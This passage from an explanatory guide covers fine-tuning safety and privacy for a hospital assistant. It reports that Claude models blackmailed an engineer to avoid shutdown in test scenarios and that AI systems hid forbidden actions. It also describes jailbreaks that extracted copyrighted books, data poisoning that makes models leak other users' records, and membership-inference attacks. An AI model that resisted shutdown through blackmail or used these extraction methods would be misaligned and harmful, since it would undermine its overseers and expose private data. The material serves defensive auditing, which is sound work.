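Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless datasets, producing 138 versions, and gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out rose by at least 10 percentage points.

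The kind of data made a large difference. The table covers the seven models trained with adapters on 1,600 examples from each dataset, three times each.

| Dataset | Content | Versions with weaker refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions and answers | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | General instructions and answers | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions and answers | 15 of 21 |
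| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

All three GSM8K cases came from one model. Training all the parameters on the instruction datasets weakened refusals more, and those versions carried out 41–84% of the harmful requests. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed the rate by up to 26 percentage points.

The MedQA result shouldn't reassure the hospital much, because the hospital's messages and free-form replies look more like Alpaca than like an exam. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in which Cao and colleagues saw almost no change. Different training settings or tests could explain the different results, so a developer can't rely on a list of safe datasets.

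Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted a simple classifier to each original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifier still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models. The separation shrank only at the last token before the answer, and it shrank most in the models whose refusals had weakened most. This suggests that developers need to restore the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, but don't need to teach the models to recognize harmful requests again.

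### Data that improved behavior

Training data can also improve behavior on subjects it doesn't mention. Anthropic had found that Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs across three such tests.

They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data brought it down to about 1%. A dataset of 3 million tokens, instead of 85 million, did just as well. In it, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave careful advice. This dataset also gave the best result on a broader set of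 behavior tests. Its success depended on the quality of the answers. The rate was 19% without a final step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though few if any of the texts were about blackmail. Documents also taught the constitution's content better than conversations did. Similarly, the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted lasted better when it came from documents.

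These results come from older models and a limited set of tests, and Anthropic was testing its own products. Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, cautioned in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Similarly, in Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt, training on scenarios like the test improved the test score but not behavior on separate audits, so a developer who measured only the score would have thought the problem was solved.

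### Comparing the model before and after

The hospital can turn these findings into a routine that it repeats whenever the data changes:

1. Keep a copy of the starting model, and choose the test prompts before training.
2. Include subjects that the data doesn't cover, such as money, politics and programming, along with harmful requests that the assistant should refuse.
3. Put some of these prompts in the format of the training data, for example as a patient's message.
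4. Fine-tune a control model on the same messages with replies that doctors have checked.
5. Give every version the same prompts, sample several answers to each, and repeat the training with at least three random seeds.
6. For every synthetic or edited record, write down which model produced it, its version and instructions, and which base model it came from.

The control separates the effect of the replies from the effect of fine-tuning. If refusals weaken in both models, correcting the replies won't help. The hospital doesn't need to check all 50,000 replies. It can train both models on the same 1,600 messages, a number that was enough to weaken refusals in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. Checking the replies to those messages would take about 53 hours at two minutes each.

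Domingues and colleagues provide a model for the scoring. They measure eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and leave out any question on the subject of the training data. For each behavior they calculate:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If deception rises from 2% to 10% of answers, Δ is 0.08. The same 8-point rise from 60% to 68% gives a Δ of 0.20, because fewer answers were left that could become deceptive. Developers should therefore report the raw rates as well.

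Models with the same overall score can behave differently. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behavior differed by more than 0.20. They also track refusals, coherence and general ability, because a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned. If ability drops by more than five points while misbehavior rises, they mark the result as uncertain.

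The number of prompts matters too. If dangerous answers rise from 2% to 4% on 400 prompts, that is a change from 8 answers to 16, which could be chance. On 2,000 prompts, the same rise would be strong evidence of a real change.

The training data lacks urgent messages like the one from the man with chest pain. Nurses can write 300 such messages, based on calls they remember, and count how often each model tells the patient to get help immediately. If the original model does so in 290 drafts and the fine-tuned one in 220, the reassuring replies in the training data have probably taught the model to reassure patients who need immediate help. The hospital can then add urgent examples to the data or have the software send such messages straight to a nurse.

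#### What the tests can miss

The fish recipes show that a model can behave well on every ordinary question and still misbehave when a certain subject comes up. It helps to test with the format and topics of the training data, but only if the hospital knows which details matter. Tests can also easily miss subliminal learning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes picks up a related trait, such as a preference for a similar color, more strongly than the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's trait alone may find nothing.

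Changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined, as OpenAI's did, so the hospital should also test the final combination. Most of these studies use a language model to grade the answers, and its mistakes affect the results, so nurses should grade a sample themselves. Published tests can end up in later training data, which is why Kutasov and colleagues used models that Anthropic had pretrained before it publicly described the blackmail scenario. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

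Some problems will appear only once the software is in use. The hospital's staff read every draft before sending it, so the software can record which drafts they correct and why. If nurses start adding "call us today" to more drafts after an update, the hospital can return to the previous version while it looks for the cause.

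## Measuring what a model has memorized

An assistant can pass every behavior test and still have memorized a patient's phone number. Nurses would notice only if the number appeared in a draft, and an outsider might ask for it in ways no nurse would. The hospital therefore has to test separately for memorized data.

Many tests of memorization look for extraction. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) points out that memorization is broader than extraction. A model may have memorized a record that no known prompt makes it output.

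### What raises memorization

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models output more of their training data word for word when the model was larger, the text was repeated more often in the corpus, or the prompt was longer. The relationships were roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of a given factor added about the same amount of memorized output.

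Repetition is the factor in memorization that developers control most. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, cites an experiment in which models trained on a corpus with duplicates produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on a deduplicated one. It also cites a study in which text with few copies was seldom memorized. That finding is less reassuring for fine-tuning, because developers often train on a small dataset several times, and each pass is another repetition.

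Unusual content also matters. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that the training examples easiest to recognize from a model's responses tended to be longer and to contain more distinctive words. A likely reason is that the model already predicts common phrases well, so training on them barely changes its parameters. The name of the site manager for the Millbrook bridge repair is harder to predict, so training on it changes the parameters more.

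Models also tend to forget examples that appear only early in training. According to the survey by Xiong and colleagues, the fine-tuning method matters too. In one comparison, training only a model's final layer carried the highest risk, and training adapters carried less. In a study of code models, the models kept most of the text they had memorized during fine-tuning after later reinforcement learning, but memorized little of the reinforcement learning data.

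### Prompting with the start of a record

The most common test checks whether a model can finish a training example:

1. Take a passage from the training data and split it into a beginning and a continuation, usually 50 tokens each.
2. Give the model the beginning.
3. Compare its output with the real continuation.

In 2021, researchers recovered hundreds of memorized examples from OpenAI's GPT-2 by prompting it with fragments of text. In 2023, another team made ChatGPT depart from its trained behavior and emit training data up to 150 times as often as in ordinary use. Both models are long out of date, but the attacks showed that extraction works on real systems, including ones trained to behave as assistants.

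The simplest version of the test makes one attempt, in which the model picks the most likely token at every step. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show that this is unreliable, because most services choose tokens partly at random and a user can ask again. The probability q that one attempt produces the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

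q = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

The probability that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose the model gives each digit of a ten-digit phone number a probability of 63%. Then q, the chance that a single attempt produces the whole number, is about 1%. With 69 attempts, the chance of producing it at least once is about 50%, and with 299 it is 95%. At 90% per digit, q is 35%, and two attempts are more likely than not to produce the number at least once.

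Someone with the model's files can calculate q without making the attempts, by feeding in the real text, reading off the probability of each token and multiplying the probabilities together. The hospital can do this for thousands of records, even when q is far too small to observe by sampling.

#### Books from commercial models

Commercial chatbots have filters and trained refusals meant to stop them from reciting protected text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book and, if it continued correctly, kept asking for more. For two of the models, they first had to use a jailbreak, a prompt altered to get past refusals. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

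| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage | Jailbreak needed | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes | $1.37 |

The researchers counted a passage only if it matched the book almost exactly, in the right order, for at least 100 words, and they excluded any words that differed. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

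These are single runs, mostly the best one for each model and book, and the settings differed between models, so the results can't be used to rank the models. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced over 94% of four books, two of them still under copyright. GPT-4.1's low figure also partly reflects its refusals. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, and Ahmed and colleagues recovered more when they started again at each later chapter and retried after refusals.

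The researchers told the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the method still worked on some of the systems. Courts have begun to rule on memorized text, which the section on removing data covers. The study is relevant to privacy because it shows that a refusal can hide text that is still in the model. It is weaker evidence about a patient's message to a nurse, because such a message, unlike a famous book, is not copied all over the web.

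#### Text the model almost remembers

A model may have memorized the first nine digits of a phone number but rank the correct tenth digit second. If it always picks the most likely token, it will get the number wrong every time, and a test that only checks whether the output contains the full number will not detect the leak.

Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, counted how often a model nearly reproduces a training passage. They gave a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters the beginnings of 7,000 training passages and checked its predictions for the last ten tokens of each. The model ranked the correct token first at all ten positions in 10.5% of passages, and missed one or two in another 18.7%. For computer code, it got all ten right in more than 40% of passages. Larger models missed fewer tokens on average.

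They then tried to recover the near misses with a method they call membership decoding. At each step, the method takes the 20 most likely tokens and compares the model's probabilities for them with those of a much smaller model, which has memorized less. Suppose the large model gives "6" a probability of 45% and "7" a probability of 40%, while the small one gives them 50% and 2%. The "7" is a better guess at the training data, because the large model gives it 20 times the probability that the small one does, while both give "6" a similar probability.

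Membership decoding recovered 9.1% of the passages with one miss and 0.2% of those with two. It recovered only 87.1% of the passages with no misses, all of which the ordinary method gets right. An attacker who ran both methods would raise the total from 10.5% to only about 11%. The attack needs the service to return token probabilities and weakens as the service returns fewer of them, so the hospital can block this version by having its assistant return only text.

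Chen and Shokri go too far in describing the other 89.5% of passages as partially memorized. That group includes passages where the model got most of the tokens wrong. Any competent model will correctly guess some words of an unfamiliar sentence, and even ten correct tokens can be luck.

### The dispute over what counts as memorization

Researchers in this field disagree most about how often a model guesses text correctly without having memorized it. Some count any reproduced training text as extraction, even if it is short or the prompt revealed most of it. Others, including Morris and colleagues, whose measure of storage appeared earlier, argue that extraction is poor evidence of memorization because models can also produce text they never trained on.

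In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides leave out a comparison with similar text that was not in the training data. Without running the same test on such text, one cannot tell whether a probability is high enough to indicate memorization. In an extreme case, the prompt includes a passage and an instruction to repeat it. A capable model does this equally well whether or not the passage was in its training data, so its success is not evidence of memorization.

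The same problem affected a published method for finding a short prompt that makes a model output a longer target text. The method had found such a prompt for a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues reproduced that result, then got the same model to output a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

They turn the comparison into a statistical test. Each candidate passage gets a score, such as q, and so does each of N control passages from outside the training data. The test then calculates:

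p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

If a message scores higher than all 999 controls, the p-value is 0.001. A message that was not in the training data would score that high only one time in a thousand, provided it resembles the controls.

In tests on Wikipedia passages, shorter continuations were easier to predict without memorization. An OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters correctly completed ten tokens for 7.54% of passages in its training data and 1.84% of passages outside it. About 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84 ÷ 7.54) could therefore be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only control passage behind the 0.04% turned out to have been in the training data. Chen and Shokri's main results use ten-token endings, so some of their fully correct passages were probably predictable rather than memorized.

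The comparison can also reveal memorization that no attacker could exploit. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on whole books, using a later book by the same author as the control. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some passages with a q of about 10⁻²¹ counted as memorized because the control book's own prose never scored that high. Extracting such a passage would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison and would come out within a realistic number of attempts.

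With good controls, this answers the objection that extraction proves nothing, but good controls are hard to find. The Wikipedia controls came from articles dated after the training data ended. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues warn that membership tests using this kind of split can end up detecting the date of a text, because newer text differs in subject and wording. If newer articles are also harder to predict, the false-positive rate for the older ones is higher than 1.84%. The hospital can avoid this problem by setting aside a random sample of its own messages as controls before training.

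### Planting canaries

Real records make awkward test material, because nobody knows in advance which ones a model will memorize. A canary is an invented record, so the tester decides what the secret is and how often it appears. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced the method, along with a measure called exposure. The tester puts a random secret into the training data, trains the model, and ranks every possible secret by how likely the model finds it. If the true one has rank r among N possibilities:

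exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

With four-digit codes, N is 10,000, so a code that ranks first has an exposure of 13.3, and one that ranks tenth has an exposure of 10. If the model memorized nothing, the true code will on average rank near the middle. Jagielski (2023) points out in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that the exposure at that rank is about 1, not 0. About one canary in 2ˣ will have an exposure of x or more by chance, so a single reading of 6 or 7 among 100 canaries is little evidence of memorization.

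Exposure can detect memorization too weak to show up in the output. It doesn't give the probability that the model will output the code, because even the top-ranked code may be less likely than some other text.

#### Why the design of the canary matters

The largest recent study of canaries in fine-tuning is OpenAI's *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to rewrite clumsy emails. Each canary paired an email with a rewrite that ended in a four-digit code. In some canaries the original email also contained the code, and in others the researchers had blanked it out. As is common in fine-tuning, the loss covered only the rewrite, so the models received the original email as input but weren't trained to predict it.

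When the code was visible in the original, models learned to copy it and could fail to recall it once it was removed from the prompt, even after very many repetitions. When the code was blanked out, models could lower the loss only by storing the connection between that email and that code, and recall could become reliable.

This means the hospital could make an exchange more dangerous by redacting only half of it than by leaving it unedited. Suppose Marta Keller writes her phone number in a message and the nurse answers, "We'll call you on 555-0142." If the software removes the number from the message but misses it in the reply, the hospital has accidentally created the second kind of canary. The model can no longer copy the number from the message, so training pushes the model to memorize it.

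The results also depended on how often the other canaries were repeated and when a canary appeared in training. In one experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues mixed canaries that appeared 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 times. Those that appeared only twice had clearly raised exposure, and the model could output many of those that appeared four times. When every canary appeared just twice, exposure fell to chance level. A canary seen a few times near the end of training could be memorized more strongly than one seen much more often near the beginning.

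A tester who mixes repetition counts to save money may overstate the risk to rare records, and one who uses only visible secrets may miss the risk entirely. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, with it hidden, and with a different secret in its place, and varying the timing and the set of canaries.

### Membership inference

An attacker can use membership inference to learn that someone was a patient without recovering any text. The attacker needs a copy of one of the person's messages, or a good guess at its wording, which an employer or a former partner might have.

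The simplest attack assumes that a model has a lower loss on text it trained on. That confuses memorized text with easy text, since "Thank you, see you Tuesday" has a low loss in any model. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, correct for this with a likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA:

1. Train many reference models on random selections of similar data, so that some have seen the target message and others haven't.
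2. Record the loss of each model on the message, and fit one bell curve to the models that saw it and another to those that didn't.
3. Measure the loss of the model under attack, and compare how well each curve explains it.

Λ = p(loss | message in the training data) ÷ p(loss | message not in the training data)

Suppose models that saw Marta's message have an average loss of 2.0 bits per token and the others 2.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. The hospital's model has a loss of 2.1. That is half a standard deviation from the first average and two and a half from the second, which makes Λ about 20, so this loss is about 20 times as likely if her message was in the data as if it wasn't. If the attacker already thought there was a 50% chance that it was, the chance is now about 95%. If only one in a hundred people the attacker tests was a patient, the chance is about 17%.

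#### Why an average score can mislead

Researchers often summarize a membership attack by its accuracy or by its AUC, which is the probability that a random training example scores higher than a random example from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5. Carlini, Chien and colleagues illustrate the weakness of these averages with two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but among the hospital's 10,000 patients, attack A exposes ten people with certainty and attack B exposes nobody.

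They recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of training examples that the attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. In their test on an image classifier, the simple loss attack was 60% accurate overall, but only 48% accurate on the 1% of images it was most confident about. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no training examples.

#### The largest test on language models

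Training reference models takes a lot of compute, so most earlier tests on language models used weaker attacks, which often did no better than guessing. Nobody knew whether these attacks were too weak or membership inference itself didn't work on language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and ran LiRA with 128 of them at a time.

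The attack worked only modestly when models went through a suitably large dataset once, as in ordinary pretraining. The AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest, with no steady trend in between. The attack worked better when models trained on the same data repeatedly. A model trained once on a full dataset had an AUC of 0.620, while the same model trained twice on half of it had 0.744. In another model, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. The figures for repeated training are more relevant to the hospital, because it will probably train on its messages more than once.

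Membership inference also succeeded on examples that were hard to extract. Of the 1,000 examples that LiRA rated most likely to be training data, 713 were in the training set. The easiest of these to extract had a q of about 10⁻⁵, so an attacker would need some 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it. Failing to extract an example therefore doesn't show that an attacker can't infer its membership.

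### When a contributor poisons the data to read other people's

The attacks described so far only question a finished model, but an attacker who contributes training data can prepare the model to leak. Furukawa and Oprea, whose poisoned examples slipped past most filters, designed their attack to do this. The attacker submits ordinary questions and answers, along with examples that teach the model to respond to a topic with a question about it. After training, the attacker prompts the model with hundreds of topics and collects the questions it returns, some of which other people contributed.

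The table shows the share of other contributors' questions that came out almost word for word, with 100 poisoned examples in the dataset.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 0.04% | 2.38% | 8.44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.36% | 2.31% | 2.77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics and code | 0.00% | 1.90% | 6.07% |
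| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and code | 0.34% | 1.19% | 1.28% |

Poisoning raised the rate in all eight combinations of model and dataset, though only slightly in some. Fifty examples were sometimes as effective as 100, and a fixed number of examples worked about equally well in datasets of different sizes. An attacker who could only chat with the provider's own model, without writing the model's answers, still raised the first row's rate to 3.49%.

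The attacker made around 40,000 requests and could not tell for certain which questions were real and which were invented. A model that has learned to write mathematics questions will also match a few real ones by chance, and only a comparison with similar questions held out of training would show how many. But the rise from 0.04% to 2.38% without poisoning suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had already made many questions extractable.

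In the main experiment, the loss covered both the questions and the answers. When Furukawa and Oprea trained on the answers alone, fewer questions leaked, although poisoning still increased the leak in most cases. The hospital should train on the replies alone, since its assistant never needs to write a patient's message. The hospital's limit of 20 messages per patient also means an attacker would need at least three accounts to contribute 50 examples. Patients can't write the replies or question the assistant directly, and the hospital should reassess this attack before changing either rule.

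### Auditing the hospital's assistant

The hospital should first write down whom the audit is about. The outsider in its threat model can only ask questions and read answers, while a thief who copies the model's files can calculate probabilities and has no limit on attempts. The hospital can then proceed as follows:

1. **Set controls aside.** Before training, choose 500 of the 10,000 patients at random and keep all their messages out. Choosing by message would leave some of a patient's messages on each side.
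2. **Test real records.** For 1,000 training messages and their replies, calculate q for each phone number, name and 50-token passage, and compare it with the same calculation for the controls. Include every record in which the redaction software found something, because those are the likeliest to be half-edited.
3. **Plant canaries in test copies of the model.** Invent 300 patients, each with a random code. Train separate copies in which every canary appears once, five times (the average patient's number of messages) or 20 times (the limit). Repeat this with the code only in the reply and with the code in both the message and the reply.
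4. **Test membership.** Train 64 small adapters, each on a random half of the patients, and use LiRA to attack one of them with the help of the others.
5. **Act as the outsider.** Question the real assistant through its normal interface, with a fixed number of attempts.

In the membership test, the model under attack was not trained on messages from about 5,000 of the patients, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows five mistakes. If the attack correctly identifies 50 of the 5,000 patients whose messages were used in training at that setting, the true-positive rate is only 1%, but about 91% of the 55 patients it flags were in the training data. The hospital should check what the messages from those 50 patients have in common and edit or remove similar ones.

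The comparison with controls also produces false alarms. At a threshold of p = 0.001, testing 50,000 separate passages would flag about 50 that the model hadn't memorized. Someone should read the flagged passages before the hospital draws conclusions. A phone number matters more than a stock phrase such as "please call the front desk".

#### How to read a negative result

If the model outputs none of the 300 codes, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1% (3 ÷ 300), by the rule used earlier for redaction. This bound applies to records like these canaries, with these prompts and this number of attempts. It also assumes that the canaries are independent. The OpenAI experiments give reason to doubt this, so the hospital should repeat the training with different random seeds and a different set of canaries.

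The chance that a record appears depends heavily on the number of attempts. If the assistant accepts 1,000 questions a day, an outsider can make 365,000 attempts in a year. A record with a q of 10⁻⁵ would have a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 attempts, but a 97% chance over the year if the outsider had found the right prompt. A daily limit of 20 questions would reduce that to 7%. The hospital can choose the limit, then work out which values of q it can accept.

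A negative result is also only meaningful if the test could have detected a leak. If the canaries' codes were visible in the messages, or if the assistant refused every question, the test would probably have found zero leaks whatever the model had memorized. One way to check is to train a copy of the model on data in which a few canaries appear hundreds of times, with the code only in the reply. If the test can't detect those canaries, the hospital should fix the test before trusting a result of zero leaks.

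Even a good audit covers only the attacks someone thought to try, and Cooper and colleagues stress that a passage that fails their test may still be in the model. A limit that holds against untried attacks has to come from the training method, which the next section covers. Until the hospital has such a limit, it should describe its result in a form another tester could repeat: "After three passes over the edited messages, the model output none of the 300 codes in 1,000 attempts per code. Each code appeared once, only in the reply." No test in this section can support the broader claim that the model does not memorize patient data.

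## Training with a mathematical privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training, so it limits every attack on that record, including ones nobody has invented yet. It requires adding random noise during training, which usually makes the model worse.

Imagine that the hospital trains its assistant twice, once with a message from Marta Keller and once without it. Training involves chance, so either run could end in many different models. Differential privacy requires every outcome to be nearly as likely in one case as in the other:

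Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, and D and D′ are any two datasets that differ by one record. S is any set of possible models, such as all those that answer a certain question with Marta's phone number. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities to about 2.7 when ε is 1 and 7.4 when ε is 2. Delta (δ) is a small extra probability that covers rare outcomes where the ratio is larger.

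Suppose a model trained without Marta's message would have a one-in-a-billion chance of giving her number. With ε = 2 and a δ of one in a million, including her message in training could raise that chance to about one in a million, and nearly all of the increase would come from δ.

The value of δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset. A program that published each of the hospital's 10,000 patient records with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/10,000, yet expose an average of one patient per run. *DP-OPD* (2026), a paper on training small private models, sets δ to one divided by the size of the dataset and describes this as standard practice. A δ of one in a million would be better for the hospital, because it reduces the chance of exposing anyone in this way to about 1%.

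The guarantee also holds whatever people later do with the model, as long as they don't go back to the data. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this post-processing invariance. An outsider can question the assistant any number of times, and a thief can study its parameters for any length of time, without weakening the guarantee.

Differential privacy doesn't hide what many records have in common. If hundreds of messages show that lithium can cause dizziness, the model may learn this. A reader who knows that Marta takes lithium can then guess that she gets dizzy, and the guess would be just as good if she had never written to the clinic.

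### What ε means for an attacker

In membership inference, the models that lead the attacker to answer "yes, this record was in the data" form a set S, so the definition applies directly:

share of members identified ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attacker who accepts a 1% false alarm rate can identify at most about 7.4% of members. The table also shows how sure an attacker could become that one person is a member, starting from a 50% chance.

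| ε | Most members identified at 1% false alarms | Highest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% |
| 4 | 55% | 98% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the earlier example, the likelihood-ratio attack on Marta's message gave a ratio of about 20. If δ is negligible, ε = 2 limits that ratio to 7.4. An attacker who initially put the chance that she was a patient at 1% would then raise that estimate to at most 7%, compared with 17% in the earlier example.

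These limits assume the strongest possible attacker, who may know every other record in the dataset. Real attackers usually do much worse. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on clinical notes. With private training, the model's perplexity on notes it had trained on and notes it hadn't differed by at most 0.1, even at ε = 6.37, where the formula allows an attacker to identify nearly everyone. This is encouraging, but it is an average over many notes, which can hide a few exposed patients. A developer who relies on such a result is trusting a test rather than the mathematical guarantee, which rules out almost nothing at that ε.

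### The training algorithm

Developers usually obtain the guarantee with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes how training uses gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that gives the direction in which to move the parameters to lower the loss. Each training step goes as follows:

1. **Draw a random batch of records.** An attacker then can't know whether a given record took part in this step, which reduces the privacy the step uses up.
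2. **Compute a separate gradient for each record.** Ordinary training needs only the average for the batch, but an average doesn't show how much each record contributed, so the developer couldn't limit it.
3. **Clip each gradient.** If a gradient is longer than a chosen limit C, the procedure shortens it to C and keeps its direction. With C = 1, a gradient of length 12 shrinks to 1, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is. Without this limit, one strange record could move the model so far that no fixed amount of noise would hide it.
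4. **Add noise.** The procedure adds up the clipped gradients, adds a random number to the total for each parameter, divides by the batch size and updates the model.
5. **Record the privacy spent.** Every step reveals a little more about the data, so software called a privacy accountant keeps a running total.

In symbols, with batch size B, gradients gᵢ and a noise multiplier σ:

update direction = (1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ ÷ max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²) ]

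Clipping gradients without adding noise isn't enough to protect privacy. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) tested attacks that try to determine whether a model was trained on a particular person's writing, and clipping alone had no effect on the attacks. The planted test records didn't have unusually large gradients, so clipping shrank their gradients no more than those of other records.

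The accountant matters because adding up the ε of every step gives a needlessly loose limit. For 1,000 steps with an ε of 0.05 each, the total would be 50, which is valid but too large to be useful. Modern accountants track how the possible privacy losses combine over the whole run, which can give a much smaller provable limit for the same noise.

#### Why private training needs such large batches

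The noise added at each step has to hide one record, so its size doesn't depend on the batch size. Dividing by a larger batch size therefore leaves less noise in the average gradient. Google trained VaultGemma, a private model with a billion parameters, using an expected batch size of 517,989 text sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. Across all the parameters, this noise has a length of about 19,400 C, where C is the maximum length of one record's clipped gradient. Dividing by the batch size reduces it to about 0.04 C. With a batch of 500, it would be about 39 C, while the average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than C.

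Private training can still work when the added noise is larger than the signal. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) explain in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* that the noise is spread across every direction, while the useful part of a gradient lies in only a few. Over many steps, the noise tends to cancel and the signal adds up. They also found that the usual method for choosing a large model's learning rate from tests on a small one fails with private training, because the share of signal in each update shrinks as the model gets wider. Their corrected rule keeps that share constant.

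### A guarantee for messages or for patients

The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ by one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. In a paper, "ε = 2" may apply to a sentence, a message, a document or everything one person wrote. Readers can easily miss this choice, and it can matter more than the value of ε.

Suppose the hospital trains with ε = 2 per message. The average patient wrote five messages, and removing her from the data means removing all five. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a person with k records. The average patient therefore has an ε of 10, which might let an attacker who accepts 1% false alarms identify more than 99.9% of such patients. Delta grows even faster,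 from one in a million per message to about 0.3% for five messages. A patient who reached the hospital's limit of 20 messages would have an ε of 40.

The rule is pessimistic, and Chua and colleagues use tighter calculations available for DP-SGD. But the weakness also appears in experiments. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* reports one that added invented users to a fine-tuning dataset of news articles. The attack's AUC for these users was 77% when each had contributed 100 documents, and close to chance when each had contributed five.

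Chua and colleagues compare two ways to protect whole people. The simpler one caps each person at k records and then runs ordinary DP-SGD with enough extra noise to hide k records at once. The other changes the algorithm:

1. Draw a random batch of patients instead of messages.
2. For each patient in the batch, pick some of her messages and average their gradients.
3. Clip that average, so that the patient contributes at most C however much she wrote.
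4. Add noise and count the privacy spent as before, with patients in place of records.

The second method gave slightly better models in most of their tests. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) independently reached much the same conclusion in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*. The first method is easier to add to existing code.

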